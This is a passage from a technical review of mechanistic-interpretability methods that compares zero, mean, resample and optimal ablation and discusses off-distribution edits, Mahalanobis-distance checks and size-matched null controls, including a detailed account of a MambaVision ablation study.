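The four replacements also differ in how far they move the activation. Let $V=\mathbb E\|\delta\|^2$ be the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the entries of the output. The mean squared size of the change $\tilde a - a$ is then

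$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & \mathbb E\|0-(\mu+\delta)\|^2=\|\mu\|^2+2\mu\cdot\mathbb E[\delta]+\mathbb E\|\delta\|^2=\|\mu\|^2+V\\
\text{mean:}\quad & \mathbb E\|\mu-(\mu+\delta)\|^2=V\\
\text{resample:}\quad & \mathbb E\|(\mu+\delta')-(\mu+\delta)\|^2=\mathbb E\|\delta'\|^2-2\,\mathbb E[\delta'\cdot\delta]+\mathbb E\|\delta\|^2=2V
\end{aligned}$$

For zero ablation, the middle term averages to zero because $\delta$ does. For resampling, it averages to zero because $\delta'$ comes from an independent prompt and also has mean zero. Replacing the activation with any constant $v$ moves it by an average squared distance of $V+\|v-\mu\|^2$, so the mean is the constant that moves it least.

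For a head with $\|\mu\|=3$ and $V=4$, the three values are 13, 4 and 8. Compare this head, P, with an invented head Q whose outputs average zero but vary more:

| Head | $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | $V$ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If each head's effect were proportional to the squared size of the change, P would rank first under zero ablation and Q would rank first under mean and resample ablation, even though the network and prompts are the same. In this simplified model, mean and resample ablation always give the same ranking because one value is twice the other. They can disagree in a real network, where the direction of a change also matters.

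The formulas also predict that zero and mean ablation will give similar results when outputs average close to zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most individual entries of the head outputs they studied did average close to zero, although a minority had their peak elsewhere or had two peaks. When they ablated a random half of these entries in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Resampling reduced it to between 17.9% and 27.0%. Their resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which probably did more damage than values from ordinary prompts would have. A fourth method, setting each entry to its most common value, did slightly better than the mean in Mistral (51.3%) but worse than both zero and the mean in RoBERTa, another language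 model, when they ablated 90% of the entries.

The choice of replacement doesn't always change how components rank, but it can. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well single ablations in GPT-2 small identify backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by their ablation effects scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), by contrast, the first MLP block of the same model ranked highest for factual recall whether the replacement was zero, the mean or an activation from another prompt, although the size of the effect varied.

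### Where resampling comes from

Resampling an activation moves it twice as far, in squared distance, as replacing it with its mean, so resampling needs some justification. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues justified it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which introduced *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing an explanation of how a network works.

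The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which components matter and what information each one carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head in the "keys to the cabinet" task signals only whether the subject is plural. The program may then replace the head's output with its output on any other sentence whose subject has the same grammatical number. For components assumed to be irrelevant, it can use their output on any sentence. The program makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, and performance should barely change if the hypothesis is right. Resample ablation of one component is the simplest case, in which the hypothesis is only that this component doesn't matter.

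Chan and colleagues argue that when researchers say an activation "doesn't matter", they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input. Replacing it with an activation from a random input tests this, because the swap breaks only the link to the current input and keeps the component's values in their usual range. Writing in enormous numbers would instead test whether the network uses the activation at all, and would disrupt almost any network.

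One objection to zero and mean ablation is that the replacement may be a value the component never produces. If the component's outputs lie on a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty centre. Another objection is that the network's response to such a value can raise or lower performance by accident. A network that happens to give larger answers when the mean is substituted will seem to improve on inputs where it usually guesses too low, and to get worse where it usually guesses too high.

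The third objection is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. In this network, module M3 has learned to take over whenever M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 therefore does little damage and makes M2 look unimportant, whereas resampling M2 leaves M3 inactive, so the damage becomes visible. They admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but it shows how zeroing a component can hide its role.

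Resampling can also insert false information into the network. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", a task known as indirect object identification. If a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about Tom and Alice, the head no longer supplies the right name and may push the network towards "Alice". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the insertion of false information *spoofing*. The false information may lead the network to treat the prompt as a different one. Although the inserted activation is real, it comes from a different prompt than the activations around it, so it may also conflict with what the other components supply and produce a state that never occurred in training.

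Drawing replacements from other token positions can make the mismatch worse. *Conditional Co-Ablation* draws them from a pool of all prompts and all token positions, so a head at the end of a sentence may receive an output from the beginning. An experimenter who resamples several components at once must also decide whether they should share a donor prompt. Separate donors break correlations between the components that a shared donor would keep. Chan and colleagues consider both reasonable tests, but of slightly different hypotheses. Because the donor is random, the measured effect also varies from draw to draw, which does not happen with zeros or means.

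### Choosing the reference set

The mean avoids this randomness, but it depends on which prompts go into it. Suppose every prompt in the reference set has a plural subject, like "keys". If a head's output encodes plurality, its mean output will too, so replacing the output with the mean leaves the signal in place and the effect is close to zero. If half the subjects are singular, the mean favours neither form and the ablation removes the head's contribution to agreement.

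The reference set should therefore vary in the feature under study and otherwise match the test prompts as closely as possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does roughly this in a robustness check, using the mean over corrupted versions of the task's prompts, which change the information that determines the answer. Using a mean over general web text would measure a broader effect, because it would also remove whatever the head does on every prompt of the task, such as signalling that a verb is due.

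Token position matters for the same reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calculates each head's mean from 96 prompts and pools all token positions. Pooling provides more data for the mean, but the mean may not suit any single position, since a head can behave quite differently at the first word and the last. Using a separate mean for each position avoids this, as long as the prompts share a template and each position always has the same role. In either case, prompts used to calculate the mean should not also be used as held-out data.

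### The best constant

Optimal ablation makes no prior assumption about which constant is neutral. Li and Janson look for the value that does the least damage. To see why no other ablation of this kind can do less, write the expected loss with a constant $v$ in the component's place as

$$g(v)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathcal L\big(M(x\mid do(a=v)),\,M(x)\big)$$

Zero ablation has the loss $g(0)$ and mean ablation has the loss $g(\mu)$. Neither can be lower than $g(a^*)$, since $a^*$ minimises $g$. Because resampling chooses the donor prompt $x'$ independently of the current prompt, its expected loss is the average of $g(a(x'))$ over the donor prompts. No term in that average is below $g(a^*)$, so the average can't be either. This bound need not hold if the donor depends on the current prompt.

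The guarantee holds for the prompts and the loss used to choose the constant. On held-out prompts, or with a different metric such as the logit difference, the mean could do less damage.

Li and Janson interpret the gap between methods as a measure of spoofing. All four ablations delete the same information, so any damage beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from the inserted value. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of its effect under resampling and 33.0% of its effect under mean ablation. By this account, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect on this task came from the inserted value. The optimal constant may still cause some spoofing, since it may be that no value is neutral for later layers.

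They also compared each method's rankings with those from a benchmark ablation, which replaced each activation with one from the same sentence with different names. This kind of replacement disturbs the network relatively little. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

No general formula gives $a^*$, so the experimenter has to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean over the task's prompts and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the loss on separate prompts every 50 steps and stops early if there has been no improvement for 150. For a single neuron, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate answer. If $a_s$ is the neuron's activation on prompt $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and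 curvature of the loss at that activation, then

$$a^*\approx\frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s}-\frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

The first term is a mean weighted toward prompts on which the loss is sensitive to the neuron. The second term shifts the value in the direction that lowers the loss. If the curvature is the same on every prompt and the slopes sum to zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary mean.

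Li and Janson then applied the method to *circuits*, small sets of connections that should reproduce a behaviour while ablation replaces everything else. With 1,000 connections kept, circuits for the Mary and John task had 62% lower loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. Circuits that researchers had worked out by hand also did much better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods had penalised the hand-made circuit for spoofing. That seems plausible, but the search fitted its constants together with the circuit, so some of the low loss may reflect the fitting.

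The ranking of the replacement methods can change when an experimenter ablates nearly every component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) keeps only the components that its own method identifies as necessary for a prediction. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the other activations were set to zero and in 3% when they were resampled. Zeroing preserved more predictions partly because it also removes the components that push against the correct answer, which can leave that answer's logit higher than in the intact network. A high score in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

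Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had earlier added noise to the vectors for a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restored single parts of the network to see which brought back "Paris". Li and Janson replaced the subject's vectors with an optimal constant instead. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For layers near the middle of the network, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The contrast between layers became sharper, although no one has independently established which layers store the fact.

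These 2024 results are from GPT-2 models. Zero ablation has remained common. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately uses it as an aggressive test of complete removal and leaves resample and optimal ablation for future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for its main experiments despite calling zero an arbitrary value.

### Activations the network never produces

Spoofing is hardest to interpret when the edit creates an activation that no real input produces, which researchers call *off-distribution*. Training did not adjust the later layers to handle such an activation, so their response may reveal little about how the network normally works.

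*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing real activations is enough to create a combination outside the set of real activations. Suppose the real activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ both lie on its edge, but copying the first entry of $(r,0)$ into $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. Resampling one head in GPT-2 small replaces 64 of the 768 entries that enter the output projection, so it can create the same kind of impossible combination.

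Grant and colleagues measured divergence in real networks by comparing edited activations with the natural activations that each edit was meant to imitate. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. In Llama-based models, three methods produced distances above this baseline: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping part of an activation along learned directions (*distributed alignment search*). They did not test zero, mean or resample ablation, so the size of the divergence in an ordinary sweep is unknown.

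Divergence can be harmless. If a later layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same. More generally, a change that affects nothing downstream cannot distort a claim about the network's overall behaviour. It could still distort a claim about an individual step in the computation, so Grant and colleagues judge harm relative to the claim.

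An edit becomes misleading when it activates what they call a hidden pathway. Their example is a small network with a unit that computes $\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$. The unit outputs zero on every natural input of classes A and B. One class B input has the activation $(0,0,1,0)$. Adding the average difference between the classes changes this to $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$, which raises the unit's output to 0.5. The network now classifies the input as A, as intended, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising natural class A inputs. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related illusion and warns against relying on a high success rate alone.

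An edit can also have dormant effects. In an extended version of the same network, the edited activation gives the expected answer in some contexts, but in others it causes a switch to a third class that would not occur in the unedited network. Finding every context where this happens would require testing all possible contexts, which is impossible in practice.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train distributed alignment search with a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate of the edits. In a synthetic task, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training. The penalty can't be applied to zero, mean or resample ablation, because these methods have no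 training stage. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is lower, and that they have no general way to identify harmful cases. They advise researchers to report how far their edits diverge and to test the edits in several contexts.

### A check by Mahalanobis distance

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a check of this kind into a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The program first runs unedited inputs and calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each component's activations. It then measures how unusual a replacement $\tilde a$ is by its Mahalanobis distance:

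$$D=\sqrt{(\tilde a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde a-\mu)}$$

$D$ measures how far a replacement is from the mean activation, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The program flags a replacement if $D>2$. It labels a flagged edit "harmless" if its effect is less than 10% of the original score difference between the better and worse answer, and "pernicious" otherwise. If more than 30% of all components are labeled pernicious, the program marks the whole run as unreliable.

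Nadaf presents these numbers as defaults and gives no calibration data in describing the check. The first one is hard to justify. For a single normally distributed number, $D>2$ picks out about 5% of ordinary values. But the average of $D^2$ over natural activations equals their number of dimensions, which is 4,096 in the models Nadaf studied, so an ordinary activation has a $D$ of about 64. Unless the code first reduces the number of dimensions, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every unedited activation. A better threshold would come from held-out unedited activations, for example the distance that only 1% of them exceed. (The covariance matrix also has no inverse unless the program fits it on more than 4,096 activations.)

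The 10% rule has a different weakness. Ablating a component that matters has a large effect, so any flagged edit to it counts as pernicious, whether or not a hidden pathway is involved. An edit with a small effect also counts as harmless, even if it would change behaviour in another context.

For ablations, the distance can be misleading. The mean always has $D=0$, even if it lies in the empty centre of a ring. A resampled activation will usually pass a properly calibrated test because it is a real output of that component, and the mismatch appears only in combination with the other components' activations. It therefore makes sense to measure the distance in the residual stream after the edit as well. Grant and colleagues also use measures based on an activation's nearest natural neighbours, which can detect a gap in the middle of the data. None of these distances measures how much of an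 effect comes from the disturbance, so some researchers compare the edit with an unrelated perturbation of the same size, called a size-matched null.

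## How can losing a component be told apart from disturbing the network?

Ablating a component removes what it computed, but it also shifts the residual stream away from its usual values. A shift of a given size can do much more harm after one layer than after another, whatever information it carries, so a sweep may rank components by their position rather than by what they compute. Matched control sets don't fully solve this, because ablating a random head causes a shift of a different size than ablating the head under study.

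*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated groups of heads in several language models and measured how much of the benefit from repeated text each model lost. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers removed 97.1% of that benefit. The paper links this to the model's residual stream, where one dimension holds 43% of the variance. In a network this fragile, a large effect is weak evidence that the ablated heads had a specific function.

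### A push of the same size

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Tahmina Kousar and Tehseen Zia compare each ablation with a meaningless perturbation of the same size at the same place. They study MambaVision, an image classifier with two kinds of *mixer*, the part of a block that moves information between image patches. Attention mixers work as attention does in a language model. Mamba mixers scan the patches in order and carry information forward in a running state. Within each stage of the network, all the Mamba mixers come before the attention mixers, so a difference in damage between the two kinds could be due to depth.

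Let $x$ be a mixer's output at one token position, and $\bar x$ its average over a reference set of 256 images. Mean ablation writes $\bar x$ over $x$, which is the same as adding the perturbation $\Delta=\bar x-x$. The null adds a scrambled version of $\Delta$ instead:

$$\text{real: } x+\Delta=\bar x\qquad \text{shuffled null: } x+\Pi\Delta\qquad \text{sign-flip null: } x+S\Delta$$

Here $\Pi$ randomly reorders the entries of $\Delta$ (its *channels*), and $S$ multiplies each entry by +1 or −1 at random. Neither operation changes the vector's length, because the sum of its squared entries stays the same.

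Suppose $x=(4,1,0,3)$ and $\bar x=(2,1,1,1)$. Then $\Delta=\bar x-x=(-2,0,1,-2)$, which has length 3. Shuffling its entries can give $(0,-2,-2,1)$, and flipping signs can give $(2,0,-1,-2)$, both also of length 3. If a later layer uses only the first channel, the real ablation lowers the value it receives from 4 to 2, while this shuffle leaves it at 4. If the damage instead depends only on the length of the edit, all three edits do the same damage. The null edits (the shuffle and the sign flips) add to the original output $x$ but leave it in the stream, so they disturb the network without deleting anything.

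Kousar and Zia draw one permutation for a block and use it for every image and token. They repeat this with ten permutations and average the results. The sign-flip null leaves about half the channels exactly as in the real ablation, so they use it only as a check.

The *content effect* of block $b$ is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points:

$$C_b=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbf 1_{\text{null}}(i)-\mathbf 1_{\text{real}}(i)\Big]=D_{\text{real}}-D_{\text{null}}$$

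Each $\mathbf 1(i)$ is 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For the null, this value is averaged over permutations. $D$ is the drop in accuracy from the unedited network, whose accuracy cancels in the subtraction. Suppose a network classifies 820 of 1,000 images correctly, 790 after the real ablation and an average of 798 under the null. The real damage is 3.0 points and the null damage is 2.2, so $C_b=0.8$ points. A perturbation unrelated to the block's work reproduces nearly three quarters of the damage. A negative $C_b$ means that the null reduced accuracy more than the ablation did.

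### Five image classifiers

Kousar and Zia ran the test on three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B), using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For comparison, they used DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers that have only attention mixers. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers it from stage to stage, as MambaVision does.

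In MambaVision-T, ablating single blocks lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, and the null reproduced this pattern closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between real and null damage. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. After correction for 12 tests, only block L3B3 showed significantly more damage under the real ablation than under the null (0.23 points against 0.04).

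| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Rank correlation, real and null | Blocks where the real ablation was worse | Blocks where the null was worse | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1 of 12 | 1 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.68 | 6 of 12 | 2 | 0.24 |
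| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.50 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 0.91 |

The test can detect the effect of losing a layer's content, as it did in DeiT-Small. Ablating the second layer lowered performance by 9.66 points and the shuffling null lowered it by 5.44, a content effect of 4.2 points. But the largest gap was at the first layer, where the null lowered performance by 10.1 points and ablation by only 1.36. Shuffling had probably moved large values into channels whose values are normally small, which can badly disrupt some networks.

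The comparison is also unfair to MambaVision in one respect. A block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of 1 point unless the null improves accuracy, so small content effects are to be expected in a network that hardly misses any single block. Kousar and Zia therefore scale the content effects by the damage $d_b$. They square each block's content effect, subtract its sampling variance $v_b$ and count a negative result as zero, which gives a corrected square $q_b$:

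$$q_b=\max(0,\;C_b^2-v_b)\qquad\qquad R^2=\frac{q_1+q_2+\cdots}{d_1^2+d_2^2+\cdots}$$

The *content share* $R$ is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage from removing each block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. It is 0.20 for MambaVision-T and 0.24 for Swin-T, so the content effects are about as large relative to the damage in both models.

DeiT-Small's share of 0.91 should be read more cautiously than Kousar and Zia read it. Squaring removes the sign, so a layer where the null was much worse still counts as high in content. The first layer accounts for about three quarters of the numerator. Without it, the paper's per-layer figures give a share of about 0.46, close to MambaVision-S's 0.42.

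The comparison also depends on the metric. The log-probability of the correct class did differ between real and null ablations, by up to about 0.1 nats. In block L3B3, the real ablation lowered accuracy more, but the null ablation lowered log-probability more. Kousar and Zia also measured the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes, which doesn't change when a network becomes uniformly more or less confident. Real and null ablations changed this rank almost equally in MambaVision-T, so Kousar and Zia conclude that the log-probability differences are mostly shifts in confidence.

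### The block that seemed most important

Ablating L2B4, the first attention mixer of its stage, lowers MambaVision-T's accuracy more than ablating any other block. The drop is 1.13 points, far more than chance would produce on 50,000 images. An ordinary sweep would stop after ranking L2B4 first, but Kousar and Zia go on to apply a checklist that they recommend for studies of this kind.

On average, the shuffled null does 1.29 points of damage and the sign-flip null 1.35. Both content effects are slightly negative (−0.16 and −0.21), and neither is significant after correction. A perturbation that carries none of L2B4's content therefore does at least as much damage as removing the block.

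The next check is the size of the perturbation. Ablating L2B4 moves the stream by 0.30 of the stream's own length, more than ablating any other block does. In Kousar and Zia's results, null damage across the attention mixers rises almost perfectly linearly with this relative size, by 5.4 points per unit. This suggests that the attention positions are about equally sensitive and that L2B4 ranks first because its perturbation is the largest, which differs slightly from their description of L2B4 as sitting at the most fragile position in the network.

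The Mamba positions are much more robust to perturbation than the attention positions. A perturbation with a relative size of about 0.19 lowers performance by 0.58 points at the attention mixer L2B5 and by 0.08 points at the Mamba mixer L2B1. Since attention always comes later in a stage, the experiment can't show whether the difference is due to the kind of mixer or to its depth.

The rank of the correct class gives the same result for L2B4 as accuracy does. On a logarithmic scale, the real ablation worsens the rank by 0.0238, and the two nulls worsen it by 0.0235 and 0.0229. The block matters only in ablations that also remove other attention mixers.

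### Removing several blocks together

If the blocks of MambaVision-T were independent, removing several together would reduce performance by about the sum of their individual losses. For the six attention mixers, the individual losses sum to 2.96 points, but ablating all six together loses 20.58 points, 6.96 times as much. Ablating the six Mamba mixers together loses 3.90 points, 3.67 times the sum of their individual losses. Across all three model sizes, the ratio of joint loss to summed individual losses ranges from 3.7 to 8.4.

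A large combined perturbation might do disproportionate damage whatever its content, so the groups need a null control as well. Shuffling each block's perturbation with its own permutation lowers performance by 4.22 points for the attention mixers. However, this control can make the combined perturbation too small, because independent shuffles destroy the alignment between blocks that push the stream in similar directions. Two perturbations of length 3 combine to length 6 if they point the same way, but to only 4.2 if they are at right angles.

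Kousar and Zia fix this by using one permutation for all the blocks of a group within a stage. The same rearrangement applied to two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged:

$$(\Pi\Delta_1)\cdot(\Pi\Delta_2)=\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2$$

This aligned null causes a larger drop than independent shuffles do. The drop is 7.81 points for the attention mixers, 2.5 times the sum of the drops from their single nulls, and 1.80 points for the Mamba mixers, 1.6 times the corresponding sum. The remaining content effects are 12.8 and 2.1 points, roughly four fifths of those measured against independent shuffles. In all three sizes of MambaVision, the real group ablations compound far more than the aligned nulls.

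Pairs of blocks give a weaker result. For 9 of the 66 possible pairs in MambaVision-T, ablating both blocks did significantly more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Each of these pairs contained blocks of the same kind, and seven were direct neighbours. For the four strongest pairs, the excess damage was between 0.49 and 2.16 points. Independent shuffles produced almost no excess damage, which would have seemed to be strong evidence for shared content if they had been the only control. However, aligned nulls produced 0.40 to 1.32 points. The real ablation caused significantly more excess damage than the aligned nulls only for L2B4 and L2B5, by 0.84 points, and the difference was below 0.1 points for the other three pairs.

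### Showing that two effects are about equal

An ordinary significance test of whether the content effect differs from zero can't show that real and null damage are nearly the same, because a noisy experiment can easily miss a difference that exists. That claim needs an *equivalence test*. The experimenter chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and has to show that the true difference lies within it.

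Kousar and Zia set the margin at 0.10 points after a pilot with one permutation but before the main runs. They justify it by noting that two equally valid permutations of the same block typically differ by more than that. They use two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an effect below −0.10 and one against an effect above +0.10. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10, as their interval of −0.044 to +0.016 does.

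The conclusion applies to the average over blocks, which can hide individual effects because positive and negative ones can cancel. In Swin-T, eight of the twelve blocks have significant content effects, but the average is only +0.07 points, with a 90% interval (+0.02 to +0.12) that barely extends beyond the margin. In MambaVision-T, L2B4's content effect of −0.16 lies outside the margin, so the test does not establish equivalence for that block. The margin is also wide for a network in which editing a block does little damage. The total loss for L2B1, for example, is only 0.08 points.

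A single permutation can give a misleading estimate, just as a single random set of heads can. With one permutation, three blocks of MambaVision-B seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. With ten, the estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09, and none was significant. In the first block of Swin-T, the estimate dropped from 1.65 points to 0.32.

Even ten permutations are too few for that Swin-T block. Its null damage has a standard deviation of 1.32 points across permutations, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.42, which is larger than the effect. Kousar and Zia still count the effect as significant because their interval reflects variation between images and treats the ten permutations as fixed. They checked this simplification for MambaVision-T, where it makes little difference.

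### Checking the experiment itself

A bug in the editing code could produce both real and null damage. A *no-op run* checks for this by running the network through the same code without changing any activation. The output should match the unedited network's. In Kousar and Zia's no-op run, every prediction stayed the same and the probabilities differed only by rounding error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, was $8\times10^{-7}$). Huang similarly checks that the original output returns after the hook is removed.

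The unedited baseline should also come from the same code as the edited run, because a small numerical difference between two implementations could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which removes a direction associated with language models giving in, generates both sets of answers with the same implementation and changes only whether the hooks are active. The study also ablates a direction in a model where it had failed an earlier validation test. If behaviour changed there too, the edit would probably be disturbing the model more generally.

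A *positive control* checks for the opposite failure, in which a method finds no effect because it can't detect one. DeiT-Small and Swin-T are the positive controls for the size-matched null. Kousar and Zia needed another for a second experiment. A Mamba mixer adjusts its scan to the input image, and they froze this adjustment in all six Mamba mixers of MambaVision-T at once. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, about a fifth of the drop from ablating the mixers.

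The model may hardly use the adjustment, or the freezing code may not work properly. To find out, the researchers ran the same code on mamba-130m, a small language model, with random token sequences that appeared twice. The model can predict the second copy only by selecting information from the first. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero after freezing, so the code does remove the ability to select information where a task depends on it.

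### What equal size leaves uncontrolled

The null has the same length and entry point as the real perturbation, but a different direction. Networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others. If ablation pushes the stream in a sensitive direction, the content effect will be positive even if the lost information was irrelevant to the task. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that $C_b$ measures how much of the damage depends on direction, and that lost content is only one possible reason for this dependence.

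Random perturbations can also be far more harmful than real ones of equal size. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compared a language model before and after vision-language training changed its weights. The training lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 9.6 points, while random noise of the same relative size in each weight matrix lowered it by 61.4 points. These are changes to weights, not activations, but they raise the same difficulty as DeiT-Small's first layer. When a null is much more harmful than the real edit, it can't be used to estimate how much the disturbance contributed.

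Equally large perturbations can also cause damage by different routes. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) moved activations by equal distances, either by rotating them or by changing their length. Restoring the attention outputs from a clean run undid 28.4% of the damage from rotation but only 15.2% of the damage from changing the length. Restoring layer normalisation undid 13.7% of the damage from rotation and 29.9% of the damage from changing the length.

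For MambaVision, the sign-flip null partly addresses the concern. It keeps large values in their usual channels, and the damage it caused across blocks still had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the damage from the shuffled null. Replacing a block's output with its output on another image ranked the blocks almost the same way as the real ablation (0.96), but this perturbation is larger, so it isn't a matched control.

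How closely null damage matches real damage also depends on the images. Kousar and Zia corrupted 10,000 images in four ways. With reduced contrast, no block of MambaVision-T had a significant content effect, but with noise, blurring or JPEG compression, four or five blocks did. Under noise, ablating one Mamba mixer did 4.1 points more damage than its null, while ablating L2B4 did 4.0 points less than its null. These results come from one family of hybrid classifiers, with only one trained copy available at each size.

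### Have researchers tried this on language models?

No published study seems to have run a control edit of matching size for each attention head of a language model. Huang compared heads in GPT-2 small with random heads, but acknowledges that part of the heads' effect may be general disruption. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) replaced a head's output with that of another randomly chosen head, but does not describe matching the size of the change.

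The closest experiments concern directions in the residual stream. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) added a direction associated with declining to answer, at increasing strengths, and random directions at similar strengths. Only the abstention direction systematically changed how often the model abstained, although the control was run only once. Each edit adds a vector of chosen length, so edits of equal strength are also equal in size.

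Other studies delete a direction, and there a random control is usually much weaker than it looks. Removing the unit direction $\hat v$ from an activation $h$ moves it by $|h\cdot\hat v|$. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb E\,(h\cdot\hat v)^2=\frac{\|h\|^2}{d}$$

so with 4,096 dimensions the typical push is $1/64$ of the length of $h$, or about 1.6%. If the activation's component along the real direction is 30% of its length, the real edit is about 19 times larger than the control. Giving the two direction vectors equal length doesn't help, because projection ignores their length. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that removing concept directions reduced the separation between concepts about 2,552 times as much as removing random ones, and rightly declines to treat that ratio as a calibrated effect size.

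The controls in two otherwise careful experiments are weakened because the random edits probably changed the activations less than the real edits did. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), deleting the direction of a false answer from Minerva-7B corrected 11 of 25 responses, and deleting a random direction corrected none. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting the direction under study reduced a behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another, while deleting a random direction left it at 19 and 23. The random edits did have some effect on the text, changing 7 of 25 responses in the Minerva study and 42 and 44 of 50 in the two runs of the other.

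*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a control matched by size. It removes features found by a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of learned features. To build the control set, the program adds random features until removing them would subtract a vector of about the same length as removing the features of interest. This comes close to a size-matched null, but the control also deletes real content.

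To apply Kousar and Zia's method to a head, one would have to shuffle the perturbation after the output projection. With $r$ as the head's output before the projection and $\bar r$ its mean, mean ablation adds $\Delta_h=W_O^h(\bar r-r)$ to the stream. Shuffling the 64 entries of $\bar r-r$ before the projection could change the length of the result, because $W_O^h$ stretches some directions more than others. Shuffling $\Delta_h$ itself preserves the length, but it would spread the perturbation over all 768 channels, including directions in which the head can't write. Flipping the signs of its entries can also produce such directions, though it keeps large values in their usual channels. The extra computation is modest, since ten permutations for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would add 1,440 evaluations to a sweep, and the runs can share the computation up to the edited layer.

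### Attention-sink heads

Some heads are especially likely to turn up as false hits. Transformers tend to direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text whatever it means, a pattern that *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) and other work call an *attention sink*. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a head by its average attention to the first token. With $\alpha_{t,0}$ for the attention from position $t$ to the first position in a text of $T$ tokens,

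$$\text{sink score}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{t,0}$$

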